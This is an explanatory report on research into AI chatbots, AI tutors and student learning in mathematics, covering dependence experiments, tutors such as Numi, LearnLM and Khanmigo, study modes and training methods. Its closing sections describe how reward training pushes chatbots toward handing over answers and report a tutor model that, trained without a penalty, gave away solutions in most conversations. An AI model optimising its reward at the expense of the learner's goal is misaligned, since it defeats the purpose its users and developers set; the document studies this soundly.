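Participants chose how to use GPT-5, and those who ignored it solved 89% of the test problems, against the control group's 77%. Both groups had effectively the same experience, eleven problems without AI, so GPT-5 can't have caused this advantage. The people who ignored it must have been more able or more determined to begin with, and a first test of three easy problems was too crude to detect that. This 12-point gap is as large as the one between the control group and the people who took answers from GPT-5. Taking answers may still have caused their lower scores, but the six-point loss in the whole AI group is the safer estimate because participants were assigned to that group at random.

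### Creative tasks in Brazilian schools

The adults in these experiments had learned fractions long ago, but Guilherme Lichand, an assistant professor at Stanford's Graduate School of Education, led an experiment with Brazilian middle-school students. According to EdexLive, the researchers divided the students into four groups with different levels of access to an AI tool and gave them two creative tasks. Students who used AI in the first task lost their advantage when the researchers took it away for the second. Those who had relied on it more heavily did worse on the second task than students who had never had it.

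Only the second of these results is dependence, because students who fell below those without AI were harmed, while students who lose an advantage are just back where they would have been anyway. The strength of this evidence depends on what "relied more heavily" means. If the researchers decided who got more access, AI probably caused the harm. If the students decided how much to use it, those who found creative work hardest may have used it most. EdexLive's account fits either reading and doesn't give the size of the drop.

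*When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) reports an experiment with 61 college students. Half used ChatGPT for creative tasks, such as thinking up unusual uses for a product, on five days in a row, and the other half worked alone. On the seventh day, when everyone worked without ChatGPT, the first group lost its advantage, but its creativity did not fall below its earlier level. The group's ideas remained more alike.

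Neither experiment provides much evidence about mathematics. Inventing uses for a brick doesn't require a method from last week's lesson, but a student who copied last week's equations will lack the method she was supposed to learn from them. The Brazilian result is more relevant to persistence and confidence, which students need in any subject. Stanford Report's *What happens to learning when AI does the thinking for us?* (2026) mentions research in which handing learning tasks to AI lowered students' belief in their own creativity and their resilience as learners. Students could lose confidence in mathematics in the same way, but showing this would require a separate experiment.

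### Offloading, surrender and the calculator

Stanford Report discusses dependence in terms of cognitive offloading, which means using a tool to reduce the mental work a task requires. Using a calculator is an example, and so is counting on your fingers. Offloading can be useful because a student who leaves the arithmetic to a calculator has more attention for the rest of the problem.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the Wharton business school, think AI has made a different habit common. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, they call it cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and reasoning. They tested the idea in three experiments, which involved more than 1,300 people and nearly 10,000 trials, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive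 surrender, study finds* contrasts cognitive surrender with using a calculator, where the person keeps control of the reasoning.

A student solving 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 who uses a calculator for 3 × 4 is offloading. If she asks a chatbot for x and just writes down the answer, she has surrendered. If she asks for x, gets 17, and puts it back into the equation to see that both sides equal 39, she hasn't surrendered, because she checked the answer. The check protects her from a wrong answer, but she still hasn't practised solving an equation, and only practice will help her in next week's test. Many of the students with GPT Base in the Turkish trial apparently neither checked the answers nor practised solving the problems themselves.

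Teachers had similar fears about calculators. Hembree and Dessart combined 79 studies in 1986 and found that students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and average students often improved them. The exception was Grade 4, where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back average students' basic skills. Ellington combined 54 studies in 2003 and found that students did better when they could use calculators in both lessons and tests. When tests banned calculators, the results were mixed, but calculator use did not hinder students' skills.

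This is good evidence that a tool can save effort without harming learning, but weaker evidence that chatbots are safe. A student with an ordinary calculator still has to decide what to calculate, so in most grades the calculator does arithmetic she has already learned and leaves her the skill she is learning. Nine-year-olds are often still learning arithmetic, which may be why Grade 4 was different. A chatbot can do the work a lesson is meant to teach, in any grade. Stanford researchers similarly say in Stanford Report that AI, unlike earlier tools, can take over an entire job.

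The calculator studies also mostly looked at lessons in which a teacher decided when to use calculators, whereas students at home choose for themselves when to open a chatbot. For the problems that Liu and colleagues used, though, the two tools hardly differ, because a calculator with a fraction key can work out 5/6 − 1/3 as well as GPT-5 can. Their fraction experiments had no calculator group, so they show the effect of having answers on demand, and perhaps nothing specific to AI.

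### If nobody ever takes the AI away

In all of these experiments, the result that counts is the score on the test without AI. One objection is that if AI will always be available, it doesn't matter what a student can do without it, just as nobody expects people who wear glasses to practise seeing without them.

The objection has become harder to dismiss now that AI proves research-level theorems. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced that, working with the company's model Claude, he had solved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a broader version of a 167-year-old problem. The solution is about 250,000 pages long, according to Nautilus's *From Solving to “Digesting”*, so mathematicians will need a while to check it. The Intrinsic Perspective's *On the day the Riemann hypothesis fell to AI* is an essay by a father who had been teaching his five-year-old arithmetic for 20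 minutes a day. That evening the boy asked if they would do maths, and his father put him off, knowing they wouldn't do it the next day either. One reader replied that this was like giving up swimming because submarines exist. Another thought that learning to carry out procedures had always been somewhat pointless.

Mathematicians often reply that someone has to understand and judge what AI produces. *Is AI going to kill math?*, an opinion piece by a research mathematician, asks whether people would simply believe a machine that told them an election had been rigged, or would want to see how it reached that conclusion. John Urschel, an MIT mathematician who recently used AI in two papers, told Abazorius in *Q&A* that the true value of a machine's proof comes from a person understanding it. These are good reasons for a society to keep training mathematicians, but less convincing reasons for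 every 14-year-old to solve equations by hand.

One reason for everyone to learn some mathematics is that they need it to notice when an answer is wrong. In *Making the Case to Students That Math Is Important* (Prothero, 2025), Jeffrey Bush, who studies educational technology at the University of Colorado Boulder, warned that AI presents mistakes confidently. That reason has weakened for school mathematics, because chatbots now make few mistakes at this level, but people can still ask the wrong question. Someone who paid $80 after a 20% discount and wants to know the original price might ask a chatbot to add 20% to $80. It will correctly answer $96, but the original price was $100. A chatbot given all the details would probably catch the error, so the user has to either see that the calculation doesn't fit the situation or know enough to explain the situation fully.

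This kind of judgement requires understanding percentages and knowing roughly how big an answer should be, but it doesn't obviously require speed at algebra. Knowledge isn't enough, since cognitive surrender includes people who could have checked an answer and didn't bother. Schools could teach checking explicitly. According to Exame, students who use AI often and have chances to learn to evaluate it in class tend to score slightly higher in PISA than everyone else, including non-users, although schools that offer such lessons may be better in other ways.

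The reply about later mathematics is stronger. Liu and colleagues argue that students who haven't mastered fractions can't get as far as algebra. To solve x/3 + x/4 = 7, for example, a student has to see that a third and a quarter of x make 7x/12, so x = 12. A student who can't add fractions could ask AI for that step and every later one, but she couldn't follow an explanation of the concepts if she asked for one. Glasses don't have this problem, because people don't need good eyesight to learn how to use them.

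This reply still doesn't justify keeping every skill in the curriculum. Schools stopped teaching most students to find square roots by hand once calculators could do it, and students could still learn later mathematics. Some of today's algebra may go the same way, and the research on calculators gives no reason to expect a disaster if it does. But curriculum designers would have to work out which skills later topics depend on. A student who skips whatever she finds tedious decides before she has seen those topics.

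Exams are the most practical reason not to depend on AI, but the least fundamental, because schools could remove it by allowing AI in exams. The Chinese students who used AI for their homework still had to take their high school and college entrance exams without it. AI may always be available to them elsewhere, but they knew in advance when they would have to work without it.

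## AI tutors that hold back the answer

Students who take exams without AI need help that makes them better at working alone. In the Turkish trial, GPT Tutor, which gave hints, prepared students for the exam no better than a textbook did. Researchers have tested several other AI tutors, and some have raised students' unaided scores. How much those gains mean depends on what the comparison group had, which ranged from ordinary lessons to an expert human tutor.

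### How a tutor chooses a hint

An AI tutor that holds back the answer typically works in a cycle:

1. The developers give the AI the problem, a correct solution in steps and a list of common mistakes.
2. The student tries the problem, and the AI compares her attempt with the solution to find the first faulty step.
3. The AI gives the smallest hint that is likely to help and asks her to try again.
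4. If she is still wrong, the next hint gives away more. She sees the full solution only after several failed attempts.

Take 8 1/4 ÷ 3 3/4, a problem from a screenshot of the AI tutor Numi in FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor*. The solution has three steps:

1. Turn the mixed numbers into fractions: 33/4 ÷ 15/4.
2. Flip the second fraction and multiply: 33/4 × 4/15.
3. Cancel and simplify: 33/15 = 11/5 = 2 1/5.

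Suppose a student flips the first fraction instead of the second. She gets 4/33 × 15/4 = 15/33 = 5/11. A tutor could respond with these hints, one after each failed attempt:

| Failed attempts | Hint | What she still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Roughly how many times does 3 3/4 fit into 8 1/4? | Notice that 5/11 is too small, find the mistake and correct it |
| 2 | Look again at the step where you flipped a fraction | Flip the other fraction and finish |
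| 3 | Dividing by 15/4 is the same as multiplying by 4/15 | Work out 33/4 × 4/15 |
| 4 | The full solution, then a new problem: 7 1/2 ÷ 2 1/4 | Solve the new problem (3 1/3) |

The first hint doesn't mention flipping. Since 3 3/4 fits into 8 1/4 about twice, the student can see for herself that 5/11 must be wrong, and she can use the same check in an exam.

Finding the faulty step can be harder than solving the problem. If the problem is 8 1/4 ÷ 3 3/4, a student who answers 5/11 probably flipped the wrong fraction, and one who answers 30 15/16 probably multiplied without flipping either. But a student who answers 3 might have divided the whole numbers and the fractions separately (8 ÷ 3 = 2 2/3 and 1/4 ÷ 3/4 = 1/3, which add up to 3), or she might have guessed. The tutor has to see her working to know which.

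Edtech Insiders describes a physics feedback system whose designers gave it an expert's outline of what a correct solution should include. Its feedback was still wrong in about one case in five. The students who tested it had taken part in the Physics Olympiad, but they noticed the error in only two of 38 cases. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but most school students would be even less likely to notice the ones that remain.

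### Inside Numi

In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) published most of the instructions they gave Numi, so readers can see how a real tutor handles these problems. Numi is part of a practice platform for middle-school mathematics that the researchers built for their experiment. Each event on the platform, such as a wrong answer or a request for help, triggers its own set of instructions to the AI, which also receives the problem and the steps of its solution.

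Numi gives more help at the start than the hints in the table do. After a wrong answer, it sends three short messages. It names the misconception that probably caused the mistake, describes how to approach the first step without working it out, and then asks a question about that step. It goes through the rest of the solution in the same way. If a student gets three answers in a row wrong on one step, Numi explains the step and asks whether it makes sense. The student who answered 5/11 would probably be told straight away that she had flipped the wrong fraction. She would lose the chance to find the mistake herself but would be less likely to waste time guessing.

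Students can also click a button for help before they try a problem. Numi then offers two possible first steps, one based on a common mistake, and the student has to choose. Afterwards the button disappears until she has attempted two more questions. This makes it harder to click through hints to the answer, as students did with the older geometry tutors, although a student who guesses has an even chance of picking the right step.

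Other sets of instructions check the AI's work. One scores each draft message from 0 to 3 for correctness, formatting and usefulness, and another rewrites messages that score badly. A third checks whether the student has answered Numi's question correctly. A filter also checks for students who are in distress, off topic or demanding the answer.

Numi's messages never contain the final answer, but students who only want the answer can still get it. The page has a button for viewing the solution, and students can skip the walk-through at any time.

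### Numi and worked solutions

Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues tested Numi in March 2026 in 20 schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. More than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8 used the platform for one 50-minute lesson and took a short test about a week later. The practice topics went up to equations with the unknown on both sides, like 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5, though FutureEd's article describes the practice as fractions.

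The researchers randomly chose which students had Numi. The rest used the same platform, with the same videos and problems, and saw a worked solution whenever they made a mistake. This is a demanding comparison, because worked examples are already a good way to learn. The researchers also randomly assigned half of all the students to a stricter rule, which required three correct answers in a row before moving on. They expected Numi to help more under this rule, because a student who has to get the next problem right has a reason to understand the last one.

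The table shows the results on the first exercise for students who had to follow the rule. The first three rows cover what happened after a mistake.

| Measure | Without AI | With Numi |
|---|---|---|
| Next answer correct | 32% | 40% |
| Further attempts until a correct answer | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Minutes until a correct answer | 5.3 | 8.2 |
| Test a week later, topic they had practised | 37.0% | 40.2% |
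| Test a week later, topic they had not practised | 33.9% | 34.1% |

Students with Numi recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts but took longer to do so, and they got through about three fewer questions in the exercise. A week later, they scored 3.2 percentage points higher than students without it on the topic they had practised and about the same on the other one, which is roughly what one would expect if they had learned more from the practice. Without AI, practising a topic raised scores on this question by only about three points, so Numi roughly doubled the small gain from practice.

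Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6.5% of the time, so the gain is uncertain. It also disappears when all the students are counted together. On the two test questions about practised topics, students with Numi averaged 0.04 more correct answers than students without it when they had to follow the rule, and 0.04 fewer when they didn't. These differences cancel out, which is why the Stanford review of AI in schools counted the trial as showing no overall improvement. The researchers had predicted before the trial that AI and the rule might work better together, so they didn't single out the students who followed the rule only after seeing the results. But part of the difference between the two conditions comes from Numi's slightly worse results without the rule, and nobody has repeated the trial.

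The researchers also found a gain of 5.9 points on the harder topics and none on the easier ones, and they argue that harder topics are where a tutor should help most. But the labels are puzzling, because students without AI got 44% right on the topics labelled harder and only 30% on those labelled easier.

Among students without AI, the rule led to nearly five more questions in the first exercise and made a run of three correct answers 29 percentage points more likely, but it didn't improve their scores a week later. Some students may have reached three in a row by guessing, or got used to one type of problem and then forgotten it.

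Oreopoulos told FutureEd that he didn't want to call AI a game changer, and that the aim for now was to show that it "has a little bit of benefit". A study with one lesson and a four-question test could hardly show more than that, and it can't show whether the benefit would add up over a year or whether students would get tired of the walk-throughs.

### Hints, human tutors and LearnLM

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a British trial that compared AI tutoring with prewritten hints and with human tutors. The trial tested LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model adapted for teaching, on Eedi's mathematics platform. The 165 students were aged 13 to 15 and came from five secondary schools. When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform gave them either a short prewritten hint about their mistake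 or a chat with a tutor. The researchers had randomly assigned 91 students to the hints and 74 to the chats.

Each chat was also randomly assigned to one of two kinds of tutoring. In one, an experienced teacher wrote the messages without LearnLM. In the other, LearnLM drafted every message, and a teacher approved, edited or replaced it before the student saw it. Students saw the same chat window in both cases.

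| Students who answered correctly | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any question in the unit after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the closest to an unaided test, because students answered that question before getting any help on the new topic. The first row shows little about learning, because students had just discussed that question and knew that one of the four options was wrong. The gap between human tutors and prewritten hints was 26 points on the second try but less than five points on the next topic.

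Students did 5.5 points better on the next topic after help from LearnLM than after help from human tutors, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. LearnLM's 10-point lead over prewritten hints is more certain. However, the comparison with hints involves different students, and 165 students is a small sample, however many questions each answered. The next topic also came soon after the help, so the trial didn't test what students would remember a week later.

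The students with LearnLM also had a human tutor supervising it, so the result doesn't show that AI beat human tutors. The supervisors sent 74% of LearnLM's drafts unchanged. They most often edited a message to change the pace (44% of edits), because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had lost patience. One tutor said LearnLM kept digging into a correct answer when the child just wanted to go. Without a supervisor, some of these students might have stopped replying.

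LearnLM's task was also easier than that of most tutors. LearnLM made only five factual errors in 3,617 messages, but Eedi's questions are multiple choice, and the platform identified for it the misconception behind the student's wrong answer. It therefore rarely had to diagnose the student's mistake, which was the hard part in the example with fractions. Google and Eedi also both have a commercial interest in the result.

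Some of the human tutors said they had learned from LearnLM's questions. One used to try to identify a student's misconception herself, but began asking students why they had chosen their answer. If tutors carried this habit into the chats they ran alone, the trial may have underestimated LearnLM's advantage.

### AI behind the tutor

Tutor CoPilot, a Stanford tool from 2024, advises human tutors on what to say next during online sessions. Students never use it directly. Edtech Insiders reports that a randomised trial involved more than 700 tutors and 1,000 students from underserved communities. Students whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic than those whose tutors did not. Among students of the lowest-rated tutors, the gain was nine points.

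Tutors with the tool asked more probing questions and were less likely to give away the answer. The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year. The trial compared human tutors with and without the AI's advice, so it is not evidence that the AI could have done the tutoring alone. Mastering the topic of a session is also a short-term result, much like Numi's three correct answers in a row.

Human tutors can also support students who are working with software. *Improving Student Learning with Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring* (2023) compared students who had human tutors and mathematics software with students who had only the software, in three middle schools in low-income areas. With human tutors, students used the software more and became more proficient, and weaker students may have benefited most. The researchers didn't assign students at random, so other differences between the groups could account for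 some of these results. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same pattern and studies whether tutors' roles should depend on what a student needs.

### AI lessons and extra practice

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which Kestin and colleagues gave Harvard undergraduates two physics lessons. Each student had one lesson in a classroom and the other from an AI tutor that the researchers had built for the course, in random order. Students learned roughly twice as much from the AI tutor, as measured by a test straight after the lesson.

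The classroom lesson was a strong comparison because it was well designed and had students work on problems instead of just listening. But the AI taught new material that the researchers had prepared carefully, whereas most students at home want help with an exercise they are stuck on. Harvard physics students are also probably better than most 13-year-olds at working through a lesson alone. Students were tested immediately, so it is unclear how much of the advantage lasted.

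Rori, an AI mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, reached much less privileged students. In a 2024 trial by Henkel and colleagues, about 1,000 students in grades 3 to 9 at eleven schools in Ghana could use it in two short sessions a week. When a student made a mistake, Rori gave a hint first and showed the worked solution only if the student was still stuck. Their scores rose by 0.36 SD more than those of students without Rori, at a cost of about $5 per student.

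These students used Rori during study hall, on top of their normal mathematics lessons, so the gain may come partly from doing more mathematics, which a workbook could also have provided. Edtech Insiders points out that students were still using Rori when researchers tested them, so the trial doesn't show how much they would have retained after stopping. It is similarly unclear what caused the gain in the more recent trial of Google's Guided Learning in Sierra Leone.

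### What happened to Khanmigo

Khanmigo is Khan Academy's AI tutor, and it coaches students without giving them the answer. Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free online lessons and exercises, started it in 2023 as one of the first tutors of its kind in US schools. In Science News Explores, Wendy Orlando described it as discontinued but still available.

Khan Academy's own announcements don't support the first part of that description. *New AI Tools Bring Interactive Diagrams and Targeted Practice* presents new Khanmigo features for the school year that began in autumn 2026, and *Learning in the Open* says a redesigned version would reach Khan Academy's partner school districts that summer. The confusion may come from the redesign. Khanmigo began as a small icon in the corner of the page that students could click to start a chat. Khan, the organisation's founder, writes in *Khanmigo's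 First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that in the new tools it is "no longer an add-on" but part of the practice problems.

Meyer, in *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*, notes that Microsoft had paid for teachers' licences in 49 countries, and asks why Khanmigo wouldn't sell on its own if it was about to transform education. Oreopoulos and Low report that Khan Academy's leaders had conceded Khanmigo was "a non-event" for most students. The product seems to have outlived the original idea of a chat tutor that students would seek out when they needed help.

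*One Click Away* reports the best evaluation of that original version. Over two school years, Oreopoulos and Low studied students who were behind in mathematics at 18 middle schools in the Tennessee county where they later tested Numi. They randomly chose which grades in each school would use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial sessions. The other grades had their usual remedial teaching, which in most schools included other practice software.

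On the district's regular mathematics test, students in the Khanmigo grades gained about 0.06 SD more per school year, and 0.08 SD more in the second year. Many students left the remedial sessions as they improved, so the average includes some who were no longer using the program. For a student who took part for the whole second year, the estimated gain is 0.14 SD.

Khanmigo itself may have contributed little to this. The program also gave students about 30 minutes of practice a week on problems matched to their level. An earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo found gains of 0.0047 SD per hour of practice on average, and 0.0086 in the classrooms that used the time best. The gain in this trial was within that range, at 0.0072 SD per hour. Students who mastered more skills improved more. Once Oreopoulos and Low accounted for this, students who chatted more with Khanmigo did no better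 than the rest. The trial tested the whole program at once, so it can't rule out that Khanmigo helped the students who used it.

Most students used it very little. Although 96% sent it at least one message, the typical student messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercises where they had made a mistake. Oreopoulos and Low sorted the messages that students sent:

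| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested request | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low effort, such as "idk" or asking for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off task, such as asking for a joke or an essay | 9.3% |

Most of these messages show little sign that students were trying to understand the concepts. One student demanded the answer, saying there was no point in trying again after getting the problem wrong. A reply containing only an answer isn't necessarily a bad sign, though, because many of Khanmigo's questions have numerical answers.

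In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by itself shortly after the page loaded, but students didn't send noticeably more messages. Numi instead started a walk-through when a student made a mistake, and students under the three-in-a-row rule completed an average of 2.3 walk-throughs in a single lesson. This suggests that students use a tutor more when it is part of the exercise than when it is in a window beside it. Khan Academy's redesign follows a similar idea, but the trial ended before most schools had it.

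### How large the gains are

Human tutoring raises achievement by 0.29 to 0.37 SD on average, according to the SCALE Initiative's *Homework helper or AI tutor*. The table puts the AI results on the same scale. For Numi and LearnLM, this means dividing the difference in percentage points by the standard deviation of scores on a single right-or-wrong question.

| AI tutor | What the other students had | Effect without AI |
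|---|---|---|
| Numi, with the three-in-a-row rule | The same software with worked solutions | 0.07 SD |
| Khanmigo with Khan Academy | Usual remedial lessons, often with software | 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
| LearnLM with a supervisor | A human tutor alone | 0.11 SD |
| LearnLM with a supervisor | Prewritten hints | 0.20 SD |
| Rori | No extra sessions with an AI tutor | 0.36 SD |

The largest effect comes from the trial whose comparison group got the least help. Rori's effect would probably have been smaller if its comparison group had used software with worked solutions, and Numi's might have been much larger if its comparison group had sat in a study hall with no mathematics. Effects measured with a single question also tend to look small in standard deviations, because luck plays a large part in whether a student gets one question right. Numi's effect of 0.07 SD might have been somewhat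 larger on a full-length test.

Numi and Khanmigo have small effects compared with human tutoring, but they also cost much less. Khanmigo cost about $15 per student a year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars. A gain of 0.06 SD could reasonably be worth about $15 per student to a school that already runs remedial sessions. On this evidence, schools that can afford human tutors have no reason to replace them with AI.

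### Tutors that students don't use

Students have to use an AI tutor to benefit from it, and many don't when left to work alone. In *Access is Not Enough*, the study mentioned earlier, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned students in grades 1 to 5 to use an AI reading tutor either alone or with a human who encouraged them and helped with technical problems. Many of those assigned to work alone never used it. The human support added only one to four minutes of use a week, according to Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), and reading scores didn't improve.

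The humans in that study were not expert tutors. K-12 Dive reports that one district used staff from after-school programs and the other used middle school students. Better-trained adults might have had more success with the children. Robinson told Chalkbeat that the result doesn't necessarily mean AI tutoring fails, because students used it far too little to show whether it works.

Older students don't seem much keener on mathematics software. *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), a brief from Stanford's National Student Support Accelerator, cites a study of 181,000 students with access to a mathematics platform. Only 5% used it for the recommended 30 minutes a week, and 41% never logged on. Differences between teachers, schools and districts accounted for more than half of the variation in use. The students in the Khanmigo trial practised for about 30 minutes a week on average, most likely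 because their schools set aside time for it and a teacher was present.

This is one reason the brief argues against replacing human tutors with AI. An AI can give every student a private session at once, but each student still has to decide to take part, whereas a human tutor notices when someone is missing. The brief also attributes much of tutoring's effectiveness to strong relationships between students and tutors. Susanna Loeb, who heads the centre that published it, told LA School Report that there is no solid research showing AI tutoring can work at scale in the US.

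Students at home can also get the answer that a tutor holds back from an ordinary chatbot or a homework app. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues suggest that frustration might explain why GPT Tutor produced no gain in Turkey, since students may have lost interest once they realised that it wouldn't give them answers. The chat records don't fit this very well, because students with GPT Tutor used the chat more than students with GPT Base did. But these students were in a classroom, with laptops that could open nothing else, so they couldn't switch to a tool that would give them the answer.

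The school trials also took place mostly in supervised lessons, so they show little about what students do when they can switch to another tool. Edtech Insiders notes that app stores are full of homework tools that reveal the answer at once. Students who want to finish quickly are the most likely to prefer those tools, and they are also the students a tutor like Numi would need to keep.

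## Why general-purpose chatbots give the answer

A student who tires of a tutor's questions can open an ordinary chatbot and ask for the answer. Robbie Torney told Science News Explores that developers designed AI to reduce friction, whereas learning requires it. When OpenAI introduced a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, Leah Belsky, who runs its education business, also told reporters that "learning requires friction" (Langreo, 2025, *What Teachers Should Know About ChatGPT's New Study Mode Feature*).

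The usual way of training a chatbot already pushes it towards complete answers, so nobody had to decide that chatbots should do homework.

### How ratings favour a complete answer

Companies typically train a chatbot in stages:

1. A model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, in which answers often follow questions.
2. People see two replies to the same message and choose the better one.
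3. The company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply people would choose.
4. The chatbot writes many more replies, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind that the reward model scores highly.

The last stage is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score.

Suppose a student asks for help with 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. One reply gives three neat steps and x = 17, and another asks what she gets when she multiplies out the bracket. A rater can see at once that the first reply is correct and complete. The value of the second depends on what the student does next, which the rater never sees. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, argue that rating single replies therefore penalises a model for asking a question that pays off only several messages later. (Kapur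 is the researcher behind productive failure.)

This assumes that raters prefer the answer, but people who are trying to learn don't always. Edtech Insiders describes a test in which students compared an ordinary worked solution with a method that made them answer at each step. On harder problems, 47.5% found the step-by-step method more useful and 26.7% the worked solution, and 78% preferred working step by step. A company that asked students which reply helped them learn might therefore end up with a different chatbot. Companies also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which rewards a correct answer whether or not a reader could learn from the explanation. They publish too little about their methods for outsiders to tell how much each kind of training contributes.

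### What a mentor knows

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues argue more broadly that current AI systems are "short-sighted collaborators", because developers optimise them for instant, complete replies and the systems refuse only for safety reasons. They contrast this with an imagined mentor whose student keeps asking for solutions to coding problems. The mentor eventually realises that the student isn't learning to code, and talks to the student about it.

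But the mentor knows that the student wants to learn to code, and she has seen the student's repeated requests. A chatbot often lacks this kind of information. An equation with the words "solve for x" could come from a student, a parent checking homework or a teacher writing an answer key. The parent and the teacher would find a question about brackets annoying.

The adults in Liu and colleagues' experiments also had good reason to want answers. The researchers had told them to use the AI however they liked, and asking for the answer was sensible for anyone who didn't want to get better at fractions. Their lower scores afterwards show that instant answers have a drawback, but not that the AI gave these people something they didn't want.

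The criticism is more convincing when the chatbot has the information. A student who pastes in question 7, then question 8, and mentions a test on Friday has told the chatbot about as much as the mentor knew.

### Study modes

OpenAI's study mode lets students say that they want to learn. Anthropic and Google added similar modes in 2025, called Learning mode in Claude and Guided Learning in Gemini.

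Study mode uses the same model as ordinary ChatGPT, with extra instructions that OpenAI wrote with teachers and learning researchers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), ChatGPT asks guiding questions, finds out what the student already knows, explains in manageable parts and gives short quizzes. The instructions are a much longer version of Amelie M.'s "Don't give me the answer". OpenAI chose instructions because it could change them quickly, although it expected some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes. It planned to train this teaching approach into its main models later.

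Students can leave study mode at any time, and OpenAI lists the ability to "easily toggle" it during a conversation as a key feature. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a newer version of ChatGPT that encourages teenagers to use study mode. This version starts automatically when users say they are 13 to 17 or OpenAI's system estimates that they are under 18. It displays a reminder suggesting study mode if a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment. Teenagers or their parents can also set hours when study mode is on by default.

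Torney had praised study mode in OpenAI's 2025 announcement but was more guarded about the version for teenagers. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, he and Radesky, who hadn't yet tested the product, ask how easily a stuck teenager could get round the reminder in the same chat, in another mode or by logging out. They also object that some of the product's tools leave young people to choose between getting the answer and learning step by step.

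OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) gives early results from the company's randomised trial of study mode, for more than 300 college students preparing for exams in microeconomics and neuroscience. The control group studied with resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off. The other students had access to one of two versions of study mode, in sessions of about 40 minutes before each exam. In microeconomics, the students with study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group (for example, 69 points rather than 60). In neuroscience, there was no clear difference, and technical problems had cut into the study time of some students with study mode.

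The microeconomics result suggests that students can learn more with study mode than by searching the web. But no group was assigned ordinary ChatGPT, so the result can't show that the guiding questions made the difference. Contractor and Reyes, after all, found gains with an ordinary chatbot.

OpenAI's announcement for teenagers mentions "promising gains in student performance" but not the neuroscience result. Its education team was more candid in September, describing research findings on AI for learning as "early and mixed" in *A consequential moment for AI and education*. OpenAI has also reported better student work in *Better answers, broader thinking*, a trial with Bocconi University, but the students had ChatGPT while they did the work, so the trial didn't measure learning.

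Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) noted in March that no long-term results had been published. OpenAI, the University of Tartu and Stanford are studying nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months, using new measures that include automatic scoring of chats. A comment in Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* questions why a company would need to invent a new measure to show that its product works. The concern is fair for the chat scores, because a chat can look like good teaching even if the student learns nothing. But the measures can also include exam scores, if schools supply them.

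Google's evidence comes from supervised lessons, in Sierra Leone with Guided Learning and in Britain with LearnLM. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes the British trial, which Google and Eedi ran themselves. Bibi Groot of Eedi attributed LearnLM's success to detailed information about what each student had covered, struggled with and mastered over the previous 20 weeks, according to Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer 'Reliable' Instruction, Study Finds* (2026). A chatbot that a student opens at home usually has much less information about the student, even in study mode.

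Calling a chatbot a tutor doesn't guarantee a benefit either. In a randomised trial with 2,379 students at the University of Maryland, access to an AI tutor appeared to lower final grades by about 0.3 standard deviations (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*).

### Rewarding a model for teaching

Instead of giving a finished model new instructions, researchers can change what its training rewards. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to tutor a simulated student. The student was another AI model, which often got the problems wrong. After each conversation, it tried the problem several times, and other models judged whether the tutor had taught well without giving away the answer. The tutor's reward was

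reward = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) × λ

Here r_sol is the share of the student's attempts that were correct. If every judge accepted the conversation, r_ped is 1 and the second part is zero. If any judge rejected it, r_ped is 0 and the tutor loses λ (lambda), a penalty the researchers choose.

Suppose a student gets 90% of attempts right after the tutor gives the answer, but only 60% right after hints. With no penalty for giving the answer, the tutor's reward is 0.9 for giving it and 0.6 for hints. A penalty of λ = 0.5 lowers the reward for giving the answer to 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so hints become the better strategy.

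| Tutor | Rise in the student's success (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 33.1 | 35.2% |
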